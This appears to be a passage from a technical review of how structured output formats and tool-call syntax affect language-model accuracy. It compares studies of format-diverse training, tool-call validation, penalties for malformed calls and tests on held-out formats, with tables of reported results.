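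### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found almost no format tax in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, which Fan cites. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks with free-form answers, JSON, XML and YAML. They converted one template into each format, always with a reasoning part and an answer part, which avoids the unequal prompts that Kurt had criticised. In the main experiment they requested each format without enforcing it, so the results measure only the effect of the instruction.

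The researchers tested the format and the wording of the system prompt as two possible causes of a change in accuracy. For each task and format, they held the wording fixed, changed the format, and compared the answers question by question. They did this under several wordings and combined the results into one p-value. They then held the format fixed and varied the wording. If both mattered, they also tested whether the two were linked.

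One study found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted twice, at significance thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.05, two of the 24 showed a significant effect, and about one would be expected by chance. In one, JSON lowered accuracy on the shuffled objects task from 99.2% to 96.5%, and in the other, YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

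This is good evidence that GPT-4o has no large format tax on those easy tasks, but it is weaker evidence for the harder ones. On questions about computer operations, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, and even that 8-point change was not statistically significant, so a loss of 4 points, typical of the open models in *The Format Tax*, could have gone unnoticed.

### Where the accounts conflict

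Some of the disagreement between studies disappears when they use similar schemas. Fan found a 36-point loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, but no loss with a simple schema. Lee and colleagues, who used a simple schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens, also found no loss for Haiku. GPT-4o had no clear loss in Fan's study or in Yuan and colleagues' when the schema had a reasoning field and an answer field.

The open models' losses are hard to reconcile with Fan's advice that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it. On MATH-500, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 91.4% and OLMo 3 7B scored 90.5% in free form, yet both lost more than 4 points on average when the prompt merely asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano scored only 65.4% on the logic puzzles in free form, but gained about 10 points with structured output. If models lose accuracy because they lack spare capacity, free-form accuracy is a poor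 measure of that capacity.

Lee and colleagues instead find a gap between current open models and newer closed ones. They can't say whether it comes from training on structured output, other training or size, because the companies publish too little about the closed models. Their free-form baseline also lacks Fan's prose control, so they can't distinguish the effect of asking for separate sections from the effect of the syntax.

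An experiment could decide between the two accounts by running open and closed models on the same problems, with both a simple reason-first schema and a prose prompt that asks for the same parts. The token limit would have to be high enough that no reply is cut off. The evaluator would sort the problems by how often each model solves them in free form, then use new runs to measure how much the schema lowers accuracy. Reusing the sorting runs would count lucky free-form successes and so show a loss where there is none.

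If capacity is the cause, open and closed models with the same success rate on a group of problems should lose about the same amount of accuracy, and the loss should vanish on problems that a model almost always solves. If differences in training are the cause, open models should lose more than closed ones even at equal success rates. If the prose prompt lowers accuracy as much as JSON does, the loss comes from the extra sections rather than the syntax. Running the JSON prompt again with constrained decoding would then show how much blocking tokens lowers accuracy in each group.

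## Training on many formats

If a model handles a layout badly because it rarely saw that layout in training, its developers can train it on the same kinds of task in many different formats. This is called format-diverse training. Alibaba's Qwen Team and the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi, which both make open models, have described how they did this for tool use. Their descriptions are more useful as a guide to building the data than as evidence of how much it helps.

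### The origin in prompt templates

Training on many formats is older than today's tool-calling formats. In 2021, Google and the BigScience collaboration turned existing datasets into written instructions to train their models, FLAN and T0. They used several handwritten templates for each dataset, about ten for FLAN, so the training data included the same kind of question in many wordings. Both groups mainly wanted a model that could do a new kind of task from a description alone, and they tested their models on kinds of task left out of training.

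T0 was still sensitive to wording after training on many templates. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, the rank of T0pp, a version of T0, changed a lot between instructions. That result can't show whether the templates helped, because T0pp might have been even more sensitive without them.

### Building the data

For tool use, a developer starts with trajectories, which are records of an agent working on a task from request to final answer. A program converts each trajectory to a format-neutral record of the tools, calls and results, and a renderer writes that record out in a randomly chosen format. The renderer varies how the prompt declares the tools, how the model writes its calls and how the results come back, but the task and the correct action stay the same.

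Three declaration formats and three call formats make nine combinations. Adding three result formats would raise the number to 27. The listing shows the Paris weather trajectory in two of the nine combinations, with simplified syntax. The question and the final answer are the same in both.

```text
JSON definition, XML call

definition   {"name": "get_current_temperature",
              "description": "Get the current temperature at a location.",
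              "parameters": {
                "type": "object",
                "properties": {
                  "location": {"type": "string",
                               "description": "City, Country"},
                  "unit": {"type": "string",
                           "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
                "required": ["location", "unit"]}}
instruction  Write each call in XML, with one tag per argument.
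call         <call name="get_current_temperature">
               <location>Paris, France</location>
               <unit>celsius</unit>
             </call>
result       <result>22</result>

Markdown definition, JSON call

definition   ### get_current_temperature
             Get the current temperature at a location.
             - location (string, required): City, Country
             - unit (string, required): "celsius" or "fahrenheit"
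instruction  Write each call as a JSON object with a name and arguments.
call         {"name": "get_current_temperature",
              "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France",
                            "unit": "celsius"}}
result       {"result": 22}
```

When the call format varies across training examples, the instruction in the prompt has to change with it. If the prompt did not indicate which of three equally common formats to use, the model would have to guess and would be wrong two times in three. Training on such data would teach it to guess instead of reading the prompt.

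Suppose the developer has 9,000 trajectories. Rendering each one in all nine combinations gives 81,000 examples and takes about nine times as much compute to train on, although most of the content is repeated. Choosing one combination at random for each trajectory keeps the total at 9,000, with about 1,000 examples per combination. Each declaration format and each call format still appears about 3,000 times.

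Converting a trajectory to a new format can leave traces of the original. If a tool is renamed but the model's recorded reasoning still uses the old name, the example is inconsistent. A developer can avoid this by having an agent redo the task under each new interface. The K2 Team used this method to generate several trajectories per task for its search and tool-use data.

### Checking that nothing was lost

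Comparing each rendered definition with the original catches missing fields such as the K2 Team's `dob`. The trajectories also need checking, because a call can be wrong before it is rendered.

The K2 Team at first did few checks on the tool calls in its training data. Some trajectories called tools that the prompt never declared, or called a declared tool by a different name. According to *K2-Horizon*, the first runs of mid-training (a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning) produced a model that often invented tool calls. The team then added many more checks to the validator it had written for its previous model, K2-V2, and every conversation in its later training data has to pass them. The validator compares each call with the tool's definition and rejects the example if the tool does not exist, a required argument is missing or a value has the wrong type.

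The validator can make harmless changes, such as unwrapping a definition from an outer object, but it never repairs an example that fails a quality check, because a silent repair would hide the fault in the program that generated the data. For some sources, it accepts an invalid call if the environment returned an error and the model later recovered, so that the model can learn to correct itself.

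The validator also rejects examples that contain markers from other models' chat templates. Much of the data comes from other models, which sometimes write their own markup into the text. In a format-diverse dataset, training on that markup would teach the model to answer in one syntax when the prompt asked for another. The validator checks for the general shape of a marker because conversion programs can add spaces or change the punctuation.

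Finally, each trajectory must stay whole. Training programs often join documents into one long text and cut it into blocks of equal length. In the data for the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, this split 30.2% of the documents. The tool definitions and the instruction on call syntax usually appear only at the start of a trajectory, so a block that begins in the middle contains calls without this information. The Qwen Team switched to a method that fits whole documents into blocks and splits only those longer than a block. This improved the model's bug fixes in a test without tool calls, so the test doesn't show how much the method helped with call formats.

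### The Qwen Team's 21 templates

The Qwen Team reports training Qwen3-Coder-Next on 21 templates from open models and coding assistants. The next table sorts 20 of them by how they declare tools and how the model writes its calls.

| Tool definitions | XML calls | XML and JSON mixed | JSON calls | Python calls | Text and JSON mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| XML | 2 | – | – | – | – |
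| TypeScript | 1 | – | 1 | – | – |
| Plain text | – | 1 | – | – | – |

Tool calls vary more in format than tool definitions, since 15 of the 20 templates define tools in JSON. Only 9 of the 20 possible pairings of definition format and call format occur. Templates with the same pairing can still differ in their special tokens and other details. For example, the four templates that use JSON for both include one from MiniMax and one from an earlier Qwen model.

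To test the effect, the team trained on different numbers of templates while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates. The report shows the gain in a chart but does not give its size in the text. A small gain could be due to chance, because SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and a score of around 65% therefore has a standard error of about 2 points.

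The team held the amount of data fixed, so the model didn't improve just because it saw more examples. They conclude that variety in training helps a model generalise to new tool-calling formats. The chart supports this only if the model hadn't seen the test template in training, and the team doesn't say whether it had.

| The test template in training | What a rising score would mean |
|---|---|
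| Present in every mixture | Practice in other formats helped with a familiar one |
| Present only in the larger mixtures | The model may simply have learned the test template |
| Never present | Practice in other formats helped with a new one |

The first of these results would still be useful. With a fixed amount of data, each added template leaves fewer examples of the test template, so a higher score would mean that training on the other formats helped more than losing those examples hurt. Only the last result would support the team's conclusion, and even then, a score under one template cannot show that the spread across several templates narrowed.

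The team's test of call formats in five scaffolds does not settle the matter either. One of the report's examples of scaffolds with their own formats is Cline, whose format is on the list of training templates.

### Penalising malformed calls

A model trained on many formats can mix up more kinds of syntax, so the Qwen Team also trained its model to avoid malformed tool calls. The team first removed trajectories containing such calls from the training data. It reports that this was particularly effective for coding assistants but gives no figures.

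Reinforcement learning then needs a separate penalty for malformed tool calls, because an attempt can contain one and still end with the right bug fix. Rewarding the whole attempt would make the malformed call more likely too. The Qwen Team therefore used rules to check every call and penalised only the tokens of the invalid ones. The team's description does not give the penalty's size or its separate effect.

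The K2 Team instead lowered the reward for the whole attempt, by up to 0.3. For its tool-use and search training, it did this only when the attempt was otherwise correct. Its method scores each attempt relative to others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts all succeed and earn a reward of 1, but one loses 0.3 for a malformed call. The resulting rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.7 have an average of 0.925 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The three clean attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so training makes the fourth less likely even though it solved the task. Without the penalty, all four rewards would be equal and the method would discard the group.

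This approach is less targeted than Qwen's because the low advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including its good calls. Both approaches must check each call against the format specified in the prompt, since even a valid JSON call is malformed if the prompt specified XML.

### Weak transfer between scaffolds

The Qwen Team also tested whether training in one scaffold carries over to another. During mid-training, it used trajectories from six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code. More training on one scaffold's trajectories steadily raised the model's score in that scaffold but helped much less in others. Training on OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The team suggests that OpenHands is more specialised.

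This is a good argument against training in a single scaffold, but the effect is not due to format alone, because scaffolds also differ in their tools and in how they organise the work. Rendering OpenHands trajectories in SWE-agent's syntax would not remove those differences, so a developer who wants a model to work in both scaffolds probably needs trajectories from both.

Even training in several scaffolds does not guarantee consistent results. The report gives scores for six models in SWE-agent, Mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, which all supplied training trajectories for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

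| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.6 | 5.9 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next has the narrowest gap on the first benchmark, at 0.7 points, and the widest on the second. Chance alone can produce gaps of several points on benchmarks of this size, so neither result is strong evidence of how robust the model is.

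### K2-Horizon's nine combinations

The K2 Team used the three-by-three design described above, with tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown and calls in JSON, XML or typed XML. During mid-training, XML and Markdown each made up 40% of the definitions, which leaves 20% for JSON. XML made up 50% of the calls.

*K2-Horizon* does not say how the other half of the calls was divided. If JSON and typed XML had equal shares, and the team sampled definitions and calls independently, the nine combinations would have these weights:

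| Tool definitions | JSON calls | XML calls | Typed XML calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| XML | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Markdown | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, only one example in twenty would combine JSON definitions with JSON calls, a common pairing among other models. A developer who expects most users to choose that pairing might want to give it more weight.

Training on several formats also let the team choose a default afterwards, and it chose Markdown definitions, which use 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on its data. The reduction reaches about 48% for some small tools but is only about 7% for definitions of more than 1,000 tokens.

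For search and general tool use, the team varied much more than the notation. It randomised:

- the names and descriptions of the tools
- the names and order of their arguments
- the layout of the results
- the system prompt and the wording of the instruction
- the way to submit the final answer, which was either a special tool or plain text in a set format.

Random tool names stop the model from relying on a memorised call. If the weather tool is `get_current_temperature` in one trajectory and `read_thermal_value` in the next, the model has to read the definition to know what to write.

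The team also varied ordinary prompts. It combined 30 system prompts with 3 answer formats for reasoning tasks. For questions about long documents, it used 48 layouts, some with the question before the document and others with it after.

The K2 Team writes that random interfaces "should make the model less sensitive" to system prompts and the format of tool results, but does not compare the model with one trained on a single interface. Its BFCL figures from before and after the rendering repair cannot show this effect, because they pool six combinations and both come from models trained on varied formats.

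One remark in the report suggests that the benefit of varied training has limits. When the team evaluated its largest model after reinforcement learning, it still found weaknesses, including with unfamiliar scaffold formats, though varied training may have reduced them. The team then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations aimed at those weaknesses.

### The case for a single format

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, instead used a single format for tool calls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in stages, first on mathematics, then on search, online retail and following instructions. Tool calls in the available datasets were written in different ways, such as code snippets, JSON and special tags, so the researchers converted them all to Qwen3's JSON format and discarded any they could not parse.

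Their reason is that the model would otherwise have to learn several ways to write the same operation, which "fragments the training signal" and makes it harder for skills to carry over between tasks. A single format also needs only one parser. The argument is strongest for a small training set, since with 900 trajectories and nine combinations, a model would see each combination only about 100 times. A single format also makes sense when the developer controls the scaffold and will never use another.

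But Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, and they describe no comparison with a model trained on the original mixture of formats. Their experiments do show that a single format is not enough to make skills carry over. After the search stage, the model answered 45.2% of questions in a search benchmark correctly. After the retail stage, which used the same call format, it answered only 14.6% correctly, close to the base model's 13.3%.

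The two approaches also have different goals. Wang and colleagues wanted to study how a model keeps old skills while learning new ones, and mixed syntax would have distracted from that. The Qwen Team wanted a model that works in other people's software, whatever syntax that software uses.

### The comparison with robotics

Robotics has a similar problem. Developers often train a robot's control program in a simulator, where friction, weights and camera images never quite match reality. Domain randomisation varies these properties at random during training, so that the real values are likely to fall within the range the program was trained on.

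For formats, the same idea means training on a weighted average over layouts:

average loss = w₁ · L₁ + w₂ · L₂ + … + wₙ · Lₙ

Here Lᵢ is the model's average error on the tasks in format i, and wᵢ is that format's share of the training data. A format with a small share has little effect on the overall average, so the average can be good even when the model does poorly on that format. Formats left out of training don't affect the average, so good results on them depend on what the model learned from the others.

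The comparison with robots is imperfect on that last point, because a real floor's friction usually lies between two values used in the simulator, but a new call syntax need not lie between JSON and XML. A language model has the advantage that its prompt can include an explanation of the syntax, whereas a robot is given no description of how slippery the floor is. The K2 Team uses the term "domain randomisation" for its search training, in which the interface changed from one trajectory to the next.

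In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomisation to tool use more generally. Their benchmark makes 22 kinds of change to 199 requests. Some changes add typing errors or reword the request or the definitions. Others add a second tool, usually with the same name as the right one, or give a tool a misleading name or description. The rest make the model's first call return an error, such as a timeout, so the model has to try again.

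They took a published recipe for reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and replaced the recipe's roughly 4,000 training examples with altered versions that covered every group of changes except the errors. The table gives accuracy before training, after training on the original examples and after training on the altered ones.

| Test requests | Before training | Original examples | Altered examples |
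|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typing errors and rewording | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| An added tool | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading names and descriptions | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Errors after the first call | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training on the altered examples helped most with misleading names and descriptions, and it did not lower accuracy on unchanged requests. It made no difference when the test added a second tool, even though the training data included such cases, so training on a kind of change does not guarantee improvement on it.

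The gain after errors is more surprising, because the model was never trained on them. About half of it only makes up for a loss, since training on the original examples had lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 32.3%. The rest seems to come from trying again more often, which is useful but is a different skill from reading an unfamiliar format. Over all the error tests, the number of replies in which the model stopped without making another call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462.

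In another of their experiments, accuracy improved less when the change being tested was missing from the training data. When the researchers trained only on rewording, typing errors and added tools, accuracy with misleading names and descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included misleading cases in a training set of the same size, it reached 30.3%. Training only on the other changes therefore produced a little over a third of the gain.

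A developer doesn't have to alter every example. When about half of the original examples were left unchanged, accuracy over all the altered tests was 46.1%, compared with 46.3% when every example was altered and 40.4% when none was.

These results are only indirect evidence about formats. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the syntax of the calls, and many of their changes give the model different information, so they are not format variants. The changes closest to format variants, typing errors and rewording, lowered the score of every model in the study by less than 5 points, so training had little to improve. The training results come from one small model, with one trained version per recipe, and the significance tests do not account for variation between training runs.

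### Varying the tools themselves

A developer can also add variety by training on more tools. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from 373 working tools in areas such as finance and medicine, and gave the model a different set of 15 to 50 tools, in random order, for each task. Training Qwen3-8B on these tasks raised its average score by 22 points across nine benchmarks with unfamiliar tasks or tools. Adding variety helped more than adding data, even with a quarter as many examples.

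Some of this gain may come from practice at reading unfamiliar definitions, since new tools bring new names, arguments and result layouts. But new tools also bring new subjects and new ways of combining steps. Chen and colleagues compared variety with quantity, but did not compare new tools with new layouts of the same tools. A developer who can add only one of the two would need a further experiment that starts from one set of trajectories, adds either new tools or new formats up to the same total, and tests both resulting models on the same tasks.

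## Testing whether the gains reach unseen formats

A developer who trains a model on nine formats usually hopes it will also handle a tenth. Testing this requires a held-out format, one that never appears in training. New questions in a familiar format are not enough, because a model could memorise nine layouts and still fail on a new one.

### Splitting the formats

Suppose that a developer has 6,000 trajectories and the K2 Team's three definition formats and three call formats. The developer could divide the combinations like this:

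| Level | Tool definitions | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | JSON | XML or typed XML |
| Trained | XML | JSON or typed XML |
| Trained | Markdown | JSON or XML |
| Recombined | JSON | JSON |
| Recombined | XML | XML |
| Recombined | Markdown | Typed XML |
| New | YAML | JSON |
| New | JSON | Python |
| New | YAML | Python |

Each of the six trained pairings has 1,000 trajectories. The recombined rows pair formats that both appear in training, but never together. Each new row has at least one format absent from training.

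A comparison model trains on the same 6,000 trajectories, all in one pairing of formats, such as JSON definitions with XML calls. Without it, an evaluator can't separate the effect of format variety from the effect of practice at the tasks. If the untrained model solves 30% of tasks with YAML definitions and Python calls, the single-format model 40% and the varied model 55%, then practice accounts for 10 points and variety for 15. If the varied model had trained on more trajectories than the single-format model, the extra practice could explain some or all of the 15 points.

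Both models should attempt the same new tasks in all 12 pairings, and every prompt should explain the call syntax. The evaluator should report results for the three levels separately rather than as one average.

YAML may be absent from this round of training, but the base model was almost certainly trained on some, so a stricter test would use an invented syntax. If the model already does as well in a held-out format as in any other before this training, there is no format problem to fix there. The evaluator also needs several training runs per recipe and must not use the held-out scores to choose which checkpoint to test.

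### What a model learns from one format

Training on one format can make a model ignore the part of the prompt that describes the format. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, showed this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a Qwen and a Llama model on prompts that always called the moves up, down, left and right. The models then solved 98% and 92% of new puzzles with the same move names, but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

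To find out why, the researchers prompted the models to answer in numbers but counted only the original words as correct. The models scored 93% and 90%, so they could still solve the puzzles but wrote the original words regardless of the prompt.

Tool calls can fail in a similar way. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on BFCL tasks in Qwen's own call format, then tested it on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, in both Qwen's format and ACEBench's. The tools were unfamiliar in both cases, so the difference between the columns comes from the format.

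| Training | Qwen's format | ACEBench's format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with fine-tuning on failed tasks | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, with written reflections on the model's attempts | 25.8% | 12.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model could still use unfamiliar tools in the trained format but scored zero in the other format. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. The model's output in Qwen's format broke down during training into little more than a tool-call marker and an end-of-turn marker, but it did nearly as well in ACEBench's format as before training.

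Hao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties the model to the training syntax. The zero fits that explanation, but they don't report how many of the failed calls were correct calls in Qwen's format. A fake test like the one for Sokoban would show this. The result also comes from one small model and 300 training questions.

No training method in the study beat the untrained model in either format, so an evaluator needs the untrained model as a second baseline. A model trained on varied formats that scored 26% in ACEBench's format would beat the fine-tuned model by 26 points without improving on the untrained one.

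### New names for the same moves

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues changed the move names throughout training. For each Sokoban example, they picked four random words and stated in the prompt which word meant which move. The table compares this with training on fixed names.

| Names at test time | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, varied | Llama, fixed | Llama, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, down, left, right | 98% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
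| Letters | 0% | 92% | 0% | 89% |
| Numbers | 0% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| A mix of symbols, a digit and a letter | 0% | 84% | 0% | 85% |
| Fake test | 93% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

This is strong evidence of transfer to new names. The researchers put the new names into existing examples, so the gain probably doesn't come from extra data. They chose the saved version of each model by its average score on the tests, including the renamed ones, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. But the models with fixed names had the same advantage and still scored zero.

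Lin and colleagues also tried penalizing large changes from the model's original weights. The strongest penalty raised Llama's scores with new names to between 48% and 67%, but lowered its score with the original names to 77%. Varying the names led to higher scores with both the new and the original names.

Their other task, General Points, is a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With fixed training, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. When the prompt changed their value to 5 or 7, Llama scored zero. After training on several values, it scored 64% with 5 and 72% with 7. (One of the training rules already had the jack as 7, so that value was not wholly new.)

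Varied instructions helped the models read the rule, but the models also had to be able to carry it out. When the value was 12, both models scored about 10% after the same varied training. The arithmetic was probably the obstacle, because both also scored below 5% when the prompt used the old rule but included larger number cards. Adding written reasoning to the training examples raised the score with 12 to 90% for both models.

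### New questions in familiar formats

Some claims of robustness across formats rest on tests with no held-out format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each. They trained GLM4-9B on some of the questions and tested it on others. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right.

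| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open-ended | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four versions | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Every question in all four versions | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The two middle rows of the table are the fair comparison because they use the same number of training examples. Multiple-choice training produced useful gains only on multiple-choice questions, while the mixture raised the share of questions solved in all four versions by 5 points. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Its share was 6.7% before training, 6.8% after multiple-choice training and 13.0% after the mixture. The last row uses about twice as much data as the mixture, so part of its advantage may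 come from the extra examples.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the share of questions solved in all four versions by the share solved in at least one. Lucky guesses distort this ratio, because a model that guesses at random would solve half of the true-or-false versions by chance. Dividing instead by the share solved as fill-in-the-blank avoids most of this problem. By that measure, robustness was 49% before training, 53% after multiple-choice training and 61% after training on the mixture, so the benefit of variety remains.

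The four versions differ in more than format, since a multiple-choice question shows the right answer among its options and an open-ended one does not. More importantly, the training mixture contained every version used in the test. The study therefore gives good evidence that training in several formats carries over to new questions in those formats, but it did not test a format missing from the training mixture. On a separate benchmark, BIG-bench Hard, the gains shrank to about a point or less.

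### Learning from agreement between templates

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, did hold out whole templates. Their method needs no correct answers. The model answers each training question under several templates, and if more than half of them produce the same answer, the method treats that answer as correct. The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on how far the templates agree:

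no majority: loss = 0

all agree with confidence: loss = λC + βJ

otherwise: loss = λC + βJ + wK

C is the average of −log P(majority answer) over the templates, so reducing it makes the majority answer more likely across the templates. J measures how much the model's probabilities differ among the templates that support the majority most confidently. K measures how far the probabilities under the remaining templates are from that group's average. The weights λ, β and w set the strength of each part.

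For example, a question might ask whether a passage implies a statement. Three templates produce "yes", one produces "no" and one produces "can't tell". If the confident group has two members, the two most confident "yes" templates become the target. Training pulls the other three templates, including the third "yes", towards them.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on ANLI and RTE, which both ask whether one text follows from another. For each of ANLI's three datasets, they kept 5 of the 15 prompt templates for testing and trained first on 5 of the others, then on all 10. For RTE, they trained on 5 templates and tested on the other 5. Scores and agreement on the held-out templates generally rose with more training templates, and the variation between templates shrank.

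ANLI's third dataset was an exception. Its results dipped slightly with 10 training templates, then improved with 15. But the 15 include the five test templates, so the recovery isn't evidence of transfer. The paper shows these results only in a chart, so the sizes of the dip and the gains are hard to judge.

Testing on held-out templates measures transfer better than testing only on new questions, but this experiment has no single-template comparison. The model sees every question under each template, so adding templates also adds training prompts, and some of the gain may come from extra practice at the task. A fairer control would use 10 templates to find the majority answers, then train on those answers in only one template, with the same total number of prompts. The templates differ mainly in wording, so the result is only indirect evidence about changes in punctuation or call syntax.

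In a separate test using all the templates on 11 datasets, Hejabi and colleagues compared the full method with training on the majority answer alone. Average agreement rose by 11.6 points with the full method and 11.7 with the simpler one. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed answers and false alarms, rose by 8.9 points with the full method and 8.4 with the simpler one. Most of the benefit therefore came from the majority answers, and J and K added little.

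Majority answers can be consistently wrong. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the trained model gave matching answers for 87% of template pairs but had an F1 score of only 10.

### Four remedies for schema bias

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* asks whether any remedy can make a model robust to equivalent tool schemas. Its researchers tried four on Qwen3-4B, using the simulated tasks:

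- an instruction that explains the schema's calling convention, usually in a sentence or two
- constrained decoding, which forces the first call to fit the schema
- supervised fine-tuning on correct sequences of calls
- reinforcement learning, which rewards correct actions and penalises unnecessary ones.

Both kinds of training used the same 2,000 requests, either all under the original schema or spread over seven schemas. The seven included the original, full merging, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery. The table shows the change in points from the untrained model, with the trained models' scores averaged over three runs.

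| Schema | Untrained | Instruction | Constrained decoding | Fine-tuning, one schema | Fine-tuning, seven | Reinforcement learning, one | Reinforcement learning, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | – | 0 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Full merging | 36% | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Merging by class | 66% | +1 | −2 | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| No descriptions | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |
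| Transaction | 28% | +6 | −11 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77% | +3 | +7 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | +45 | +2 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Reinforcement learning on seven schemas worked best, raising success by 43 points with full merging and 68 with schema discovery, without lowering the score on any schema. The same training on the original schema alone added only 11 and 6 points, so most of the improvement came from exposure to the schemas rather than practice at the tasks.

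An instruction takes far fewer resources and solved much of the problem with schema discovery, where the model mainly had to know to ask for the list of functions first. It helped little with transactions, which require the model to copy an ID correctly through several calls. Constrained decoding helped with full merging because it stopped the model from calling tools by their old names, but its effect varied between models. With full merging, it raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7% to 74% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B by 12 points.

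Fine-tuning on seven schemas fixed the poor performance on the hard ones but lowered scores on others, including an average drop of 8 points on the original schema. The size of that drop is uncertain. Four runs of the same fine-tuning method scored from 42% to 84% on the original schema, so one bad run could account for much of the drop.

The wording of the training requests also mattered. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, fine-tuning on requests in everyday language gave an average success rate of 70% across ten schemas, compared with 47% for requests written from a fixed template. Better examples might therefore prevent some of the drop in performance. Reinforcement learning avoided the drop even with the template requests, so the training method probably matters too.

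Reinforcement learning required an environment that rejected invalid calls and a model that was free to move far from its starting point. In an earlier mixture of six schemas, success with schema discovery reached 75% without a penalty for such movement, but only 25% with a small one. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that a similar penalty made their fixed-name models follow new instructions better. The two results are compatible because a penalty preserves existing abilities, such as following instructions, but slows the learning of an unfamiliar protocol.

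### New combinations and new kinds of change

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model on seven schema changes and tested it on others. They did not repeat this experiment with reinforcement learning.

| What the test changed | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The seven trained changes | +14.6 |
| New combinations, such as transactions with reference resolution | +8.8 |
| A stronger version: number ranges split at four points instead of one | +11.2 |
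| New operators: splitting tools by every listed value, and merging related functions into groups | −2.4 |
| New class-level structures: merging by class, and schema discovery | +1.2 |

The gain on new combinations was about 60% of the gain on trained changes, and about 77% for the stronger version. The paper concludes from the last two rows that training does not reach new kinds of change.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Splitting tools by every listed value had hardly affected the untrained model, so the lack of a gain there is uninformative. Merging related functions into groups is a better test because it had lowered the untrained model's score by 16 or 17 points.

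The average for class-level structures could also combine a large loss with a large gain. In the earlier table, fine-tuning on one schema lowered success by 26 points with merging by class. If the new model had a similar loss there, it could have gained nearly 30 points with schema discovery and still averaged about 1. Separate figures for the two structures would show whether this happened. All the changes are measured against the untrained model, so practice at the tasks may explain part of the improvements.

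### The trained model on real benchmarks

On four existing benchmarks, the model trained by reinforcement learning on seven schemas improved by an average of 3 points (0.03) on the trained schemas, excluding the original, and by 0.3 points on untrained ones. The trained schemas also lost most of the gains seen on the simulated tasks. With full merging, for example, the model gained 43 points on the simulated tasks but only 1 point on BFCL. The small gain on untrained schemas is therefore not clear evidence of a failure to generalise to new schemas.

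So the change of tasks removed most of the benefit before any new schema was introduced. The model also no longer received the error messages it got in training. The 0.3 points don't measure how well the model would handle a new schema on tasks like those it trained on.

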